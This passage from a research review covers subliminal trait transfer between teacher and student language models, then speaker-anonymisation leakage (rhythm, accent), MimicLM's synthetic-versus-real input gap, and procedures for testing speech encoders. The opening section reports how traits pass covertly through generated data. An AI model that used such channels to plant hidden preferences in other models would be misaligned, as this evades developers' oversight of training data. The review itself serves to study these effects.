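A student may also pick up a different trait from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how the student's probability changed for all 30 options in the category. For teacher trait z and student answer z′, their score is

SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of log [p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q)].

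In 678 of 900 cases, another option gained more than the teacher's favorite, and in 508 of those, an option from the same group did, such as another shade of red. When the teacher's favorite was vermilion, the student's log probability for "red" rose by 10.89 compared with a control student, while that for "vermilion" rose by only 0.16. An increase of 0.16 makes "vermilion" about 1.2 times as probable, so testing only for vermilion would have shown almost no effect.

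Zhao and Zhong found the grouping in every condition they tested, including some in which the teacher wrote Python code or solutions to mathematics problems instead of numbers. They also found it in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues had found no effect. Different measurements may partly explain the discrepancy, since Nief and colleagues counted only answers that contained the exact word, and they mention that students of a wolf-loving teacher often named the wolverine. In all their experiments, Zhao and Zhong used rank-8 LoRA and gave teacher and student the same starting weights, so their results don't settle either of the other disputes.

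The best predictor of which traits would gain came from the model's hidden states. Zhao and Zhong measured how the teacher's instruction shifted these states just before the teacher wrote its numbers, then added a fraction of that shift to the untrained student's hidden states while the student answered questions about its favourites. The correlation between the resulting changes and those from actual training ranged from 0.35 to 0.81, depending on the category and type of training. The numbers therefore seem to pass on a broad direction in the representation, which related traits share, more than a single word.

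It is less clear whether that direction represents liking something or just the thing itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with teachers that love owls can't distinguish the two, because a student that had picked up only the concept of owls would also name owls more often. If only the concept transfers, examples from a model told to avoid a stereotype could make the stereotype more prominent in the student.

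## What self-generated examples leave out, and how to test for it

Training on converted recordings can teach a network to ignore only what the conversion changed, even if the recordings contain no hidden trace of the old voice. Anything the converter leaves unchanged is still a reliable clue to the original speaker. The clearest measurements of such clues come from speaker anonymisation, where programs convert recordings to other voices and researchers then try to identify the original speakers. The scores are equal error rates, where 50% is chance.

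### Rhythm and accent survive a change of voice

In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (2025), Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi studied an anonymiser that replaces the voice and modifies pitch and loudness but keeps the original length of every speech sound. They trained one verifier on only the sequence of sounds and their lengths, and another on the full converted audio.

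| Recordings on each side of the comparison | Original speech, lengths only | Converted speech, lengths only | Converted speech, full audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2% | 30.0% | 22.9% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 2.0% |

With eight recordings, the lengths of sounds alone identified speakers almost as well as the full audio. A simpler method that compares the average length of each sound still had an error of 25.9%, so most of the information lies in how a person times sounds in context. Changing the overall speed of a recording would probably leave much of that information in place. However, the verifier had exact transcripts, whereas an outsider would usually have to rely on a speech recogniser.

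SelfVC very likely has this gap. Its synthesiser can predict new durations, but Neekhara and colleagues kept the source recording's durations in their main conversion tests. The conversions used in training probably kept them too, because the training loss compares the rebuilt spectrogram with the original frame by frame, which is simplest if both have the same timing. If so, the altered input always has the same rhythm as the target, and copying that rhythm lowers the loss. Further rounds of the loop don't help, because the synthesiser may get better at changing the voice but still leaves the rhythm unchanged.

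Accent can survive in the same way. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) tested the output of a converter built on a neural audio codec with two verifiers. The one that responds mainly to timbre, the sound quality of a voice, had an error of 49.5%. The one that responds to features such as rhythm, accent and speaking style had an error of 32.0%. A separate classifier recognised 57% of accents before conversion and 28% afterwards, where chance for 13 accents is about 8%.

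One remedy is to use a different kind of generator. *HLTCOE JHU Submission to the Voice Privacy Challenge 2024* (2024) describes a system that transcribes a recording and has a text-to-speech program read the transcript in one of 904 voices. Because only the words pass through, this removes the speaker's timing and accent, along with anything the speaker expressed through them.

### Wanted content changes along with the attribute

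A person's rhythm helps to identify them, but it also conveys emotion and emphasis. Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Private kNN-VC*, measured this conflict by changing durations separately from the rest of the voice. They started from kNN-VC, a converter that replaces each short stretch of speech with the average of the four most similar stretches from the target speaker. They then gave each sound a new length

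d = w · p + (1 − w) · t,

where t is its true length, p is the length that a small network predicts from the sequence of sounds, and w sets the strength of the change. If a sound lasts 6 frames and the network predicts 4, then w = 0.5 gives it 5.

Completely replacing the durations raised the verifier's error from about 10% to 22.5%. Franzreb and colleagues also tried a version that allows only eight variants of each speech sound and draws target voices at random from a pool of 100. Emotion recall is how often a classifier correctly recognises each of four emotions, averaged over the four.

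| Strength w | Verifier error | Word errors | Emotion recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3% | 4.8% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 26.6% | 5.7% | 37% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 7.3% | 35% |

Hiding the rhythm made speakers harder to identify and also removed some of the emotion, of which little was left. Emotion recall was 71% on the original recordings, and chance is 25%. Franzreb and colleagues explain that their duration network ignores the speaker's emotion.

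If a converter gives a sad recording a neutral rhythm, an encoder trained to represent both versions identically learns to discard the cues to sadness along with the cues to identity. The image viewmakers described earlier can also hide wanted features, but often in only some of the copies, while a converter that flattens emotion does so every time.

Everson and Ostendorf (2026), in *Preserving Prosody in Speaker Anonymization*, try to separate the two. They give a synthesiser a prosody encoder, which represents features such as rhythm and intonation and was trained beforehand to protect privacy. In their listening tests, the output kept fine details of prosody that relate to meaning, while the speaker's characteristics changed.

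### Speakers unlike those in the generator's training data

A generator also works less well on speech unlike its training data, as SelfVC's smaller gains on other languages suggest. Bakari and colleagues found that two anonymisers shift accents towards American and Canadian ones, and attribute this to the speech used to train them. After one of the anonymisers was applied, the accent classifier correctly identified the accent in 67% of recordings by Canadian speakers, 2% of those by Hong Kong speakers and none of those by South Asian speakers. The Canadian figure is probably high because most of the anonymised speech sounds North American and the classifier labels it Canadian or American whoever is speaking, not because Canadian accents resist conversion.

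If such a converter supplied the altered inputs for training, the encoder would receive a Malaysian speaker's sentences mostly in a North American accent. It would be trained on little Malaysian-accented speech but would have to process it in use. Errors could then rise most for the speakers whom the generator represents worst.

### MimicLM: synthetic inputs in training, real ones in use

This problem affects every speaker to a lesser degree, because a network trained on generated inputs later has to work on real recordings. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference that makes in *MimicLM*, a system that re-speaks a recording in another person's voice and speaking style. Its training inputs come from CosyVoice 2.0, an already trained speech synthesiser, not from the model being trained.

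1. Take two recordings by speaker A and one by speaker B.
2. Have CosyVoice read the words of A's first recording in B's voice.
3. Transcribe the result and the original automatically, and discard the pair unless the word error rate is below 10%.
4. Train the model to turn the synthetic version back into A's first recording, with A's second recording as a sample of the voice.

The third step discarded 33% of the pairs and left 8.5 million, or about 18,000 hours. The inputs are synthetic speech and, as in SelfVC, the targets are real speech. In a smaller experiment, Feng and colleagues compared this arrangement with the reverse, real inputs and synthetic targets. Training on synthetic inputs and real targets raised similarity to the desired voice from 0.547 to 0.560, but also raised word errors on real recordings from 15.3% to 18.6%.

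They then built a test from 833 pairs of speakers in the collection that supplied the training data. The table gives word errors for synthetic and real source recordings, with a real voice sample in both cases. Vevo is a comparable system trained on real speech.

| System | Synthetic source | Real source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MimicLM, before preference training | 4.30% | 15.80% | 11.5 points |
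| MimicLM, after preference training | 3.63% | 13.81% | 10.2 points |
| Vevo | 13.90% | 17.99% | 4.1 points |

Preference training was meant to close the gap. The model produced eight versions of each conversion from real source recordings and learned to favour the better ones, judged mainly by word errors in one round and by similarity to the voice sample in the next. Errors on real sources fell by two points, but errors on synthetic sources fell too, so the gap shrank by only 1.3 points. The paper's claim that this training "effectively bridges" the gap is hard to reconcile with these figures. On a separate set of real recordings, the same training lowered word errors from 12.8% to 8.3%. This improvement is useful, but the set has no synthetic counterpart, so the result doesn't show whether the gap narrowed.

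Vevo also made more errors on real sources, although it hadn't trained on synthetic ones, so part of MimicLM's gap must come from real recordings being harder to convert. If that difficulty adds about 4 points in both systems, roughly 7.4 of MimicLM's 11.5 points come from its training inputs, and preference training removed less than a fifth of that. This is only a rough estimate, because Vevo made three times as many errors as MimicLM on synthetic sources.

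The gap may be wider because MimicLM uses the tokeniser from CosyVoice, its synthesiser. This tokeniser is a frozen network that turns sound into a sequence of codes. CosyVoice generates speech from the same kind of codes, so its speech may convert back into codes more cleanly than real recordings do. Training MimicLM on speech from an unrelated synthesiser would test this.

We don't know how far the result carries over to self-generated inputs. SelfVC's phoneme errors on unfamiliar English speakers didn't rise when its training inputs changed from speech altered by fixed rules to its own conversions. But its content encoder was trained on real speech and then frozen, which may have protected it. An encoder that kept training on conversions wouldn't have that protection.

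### Blind spots that the generator and the model share

When a model generates its own inputs, a weakness in one of its parts affects both how the inputs are altered and what the model learns from them. Suppose some speakers end their sentences in a creaky voice, and the content features record the creak but the speaker embedding doesn't. When the synthesiser converts a creaky recording to another voice, it keeps the creak because the new speaker embedding has no information about it. The synthesiser then has to rebuild the original recording, which is also creaky, so copying the creak from the content features lowers the loss.

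Later rounds don't correct this, because the creak never raises the loss. A speaker verifier that is also insensitive to creak wouldn't reveal the problem either. An external converter might also leave the creak in, but it would have a chance of removing it because its speaker embedding comes from a different network. AdvUnlearn has a similar weakness, since it resists searches like the one used in its training much better than other kinds.

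### A procedure for testing the encoder

These gaps mean that the alterations used in training can't also serve as the test. A more demanding test runs as follows.

1. Freeze the encoder and compute representations of real recordings by people who were not in its training data, with several recordings per person.
2. Train new probes on the frozen representations, both linear and nonlinear, and report the strongest result on recordings the probes haven't seen.
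3. Alter the same recordings with a generator that played no part in training, and measure how much the representation changes.
4. Measure how well the representation still supports the tasks it is meant for.

The probes have to be new, as the results for adversarial classifiers showed, and so do verifiers for converted audio. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the attacker uses a copy of the anonymiser to convert about 104,000 recordings by 921 people, then trains a verifier on the results. A verifier without this training may fail only because converted speech is unfamiliar. For the codec-based converter, the ready-made timbre verifier that Bakari and colleagues used had an error of 49.5%, while Franzreb and colleagues report 30.3% for a verifier trained on the converter's output.

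Even a newly trained verifier can be too weak. In 2025, organisers invited teams to attack seven anonymisers that had already gone through this test. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attacks lowered the error by 7 to 18 points. For six of the seven anonymisers, the best attack adapted an existing pretrained speaker verifier to the converted speech. The anonymisers hadn't changed, so the earlier figures had overstated the protection. Some protection remained, as even the best attacks on the strongest anonymisers had errors above 25%.

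A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone. Franzreb and colleagues tested their converter with eight variants per speech sound. When it gave every speaker a target voice of the same gender, the error was 49.6%, which looks like near-perfect anonymity. When it drew the target from all 100 voices, the error was 18.3%. They then split the voices into two mixed-gender groups and drew targets for men from one and targets for women from the other. The error rose again to between 48.4% and 49.4%, so the cause was the use of separate groups, not gender itself.

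Franzreb and colleagues conclude that the converted speech still contained personal information that the verifier had not used. One possible reason is that, with separate groups, the target voice reveals whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The verifier can easily learn this clue in training, but it doesn't help in the test, which scores men and women separately.

Pooling recordings also matters, because a verifier using speech rhythm has an error of 30.0% with one recording at a time but can reach 3.9% with eight. To find out what the probe can detect, the tester can choose a random vector for each speaker, add it faintly to that speaker's representations, and reduce its strength until the probe misses it. If the probe then finds nothing in the original representations, that rules out only similar traces stronger than this limit. Success on held-out recordings is much stronger evidence,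 but it shows only that the representation contains the information, not that the system uses it.

Testing on real recordings guards against the problem MimicLM had, where a test on synthetic sources alone would have given a word error rate of 4.30%. Leakage figures can mislead in the same way, because if a probe is given only converted recordings, low leakage could mean that the encoder removed the voice or that the converter already had. But real recordings cover only the people in them, so results should be broken down by accent, language and recording conditions wherever there are enough speakers.

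The independent generator tests features that the training generator never varied. Someone who suspects rhythm could change only the durations, as Franzreb and colleagues did, and then compare the representations of matching speech sounds. For a change of voice, a useful measure is

M = average ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖ / average ‖R(x) − R(x°)‖,

where x is the real recording, x′ is its conversion to a new voice, and x° is its conversion to the speaker's own voice. The denominator accounts for the damage that any conversion does. If both averages are 0.3, then M is 1 and the new voice made no measurable difference. A value of 2 would mean that the encoder responds to the new voice, or that the generator changes more of the words when it changes the voice, so the tester should also compare transcripts. A value of 1 is reassuring only for features that this generator changes. Independence is also a matter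 of degree, since two converters may share a speech encoder or a training collection.

The last check measures what the encoder lost along with the attribute. The anonymisation tests use a speech recogniser and an emotion classifier, both trained on ordinary speech. Using only one of them can hide a serious loss. For example, plain kNN-VC raised word errors only from 1.8% to 2.9%, but it lowered emotion recall from 71% to 50%. Some of that drop may occur because the classifier wasn't trained on converted speech. Other losses, such as emphasis or irony, go unnoticed because nobody measures them. Comparisons between methods should also hold leakage equal, as Akbari and colleagues do with their curves, because a method that removes less will usually preserve more.

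### An experiment with four sources of inputs

These tests can show whether an encoder still holds the speaker's voice, but not whether self-generated inputs were the reason it lost it. That takes an experiment in which only the source of the inputs differs. An encoder and a synthesiser would first train together on inputs altered by fixed rules until the system can convert voices. The experimenter would then make four copies and continue training each with a different source:

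- **Fixed rules:** pitch and resonance changes, as before.
- **Frozen snapshot:** conversions by a saved copy of the model from the moment of the split.
- **External generator:** conversions by a finished model with a different design and different training data.
- **Current model:** conversions by the copy in training, with no gradients passing through the conversion.

Comparing the snapshot with the fixed rules shows what neural conversion adds. Comparing the current model with the snapshot shows what updating the generator adds. The external generator shows whether an outside network covers features the model misses.

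All four runs need a trainable encoder, the same recordings and the same training target. The three converters also need the same choice of new voices. Compute is harder to equalize because making a conversion takes time. If an update takes three units of compute and a conversion takes one, the run with fixed rules should get four updates for every three in the run with the current model. Neekhara and colleagues matched the number of passes through the data, which doesn't account for the compute used in conversion.

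The sets of altered inputs may also differ in how heavily they were altered. The experimenter should measure how much of the original voice and how many of the words survive in each set. Otherwise, an external converter might score better only because it changes voices more thoroughly. The experimenter should measure leakage by training new probes on the encoder's output for real recordings of new speakers. Some of these probes should take the whole sequence as input, because averaging over frames discards most of the rhythm. Repeating every run from several random starting points would show whether small differences are real.

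Published studies have run parts of this experiment.

| Study | Sources compared | Encoder | Leakage measured in the representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfVC (Neekhara and colleagues) | Fixed rules; current model | Frozen | No |
| PseudoVC (Cao and colleagues) | Fixed rules; frozen earlier model of similar design | Partly trainable | No |
| ContentVec (Qian and colleagues) | Fixed rules; no alteration | Trainable | Yes |
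| Back-translation of reviews (Subramanian and colleagues) | Fixed word dropping, with and without the current model's rewrites | Trainable | Not for this encoder |

Seed-VC, SynthVC and MimicLM used external generators, but their published comparisons don't include the other three sources. The study of on-policy consistency training comes close to comparing a snapshot with the current model, but as sources of training targets rather than inputs, and it measured only behaviour.

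It is hard to predict whether the current model would beat the snapshot. The toy model of voice conversion suggests it would, but Cao and colleagues got similar results from three frozen converters, which suggests the difference may be small. Both findings concern the synthesiser's output, and a trainable encoder could respond differently.
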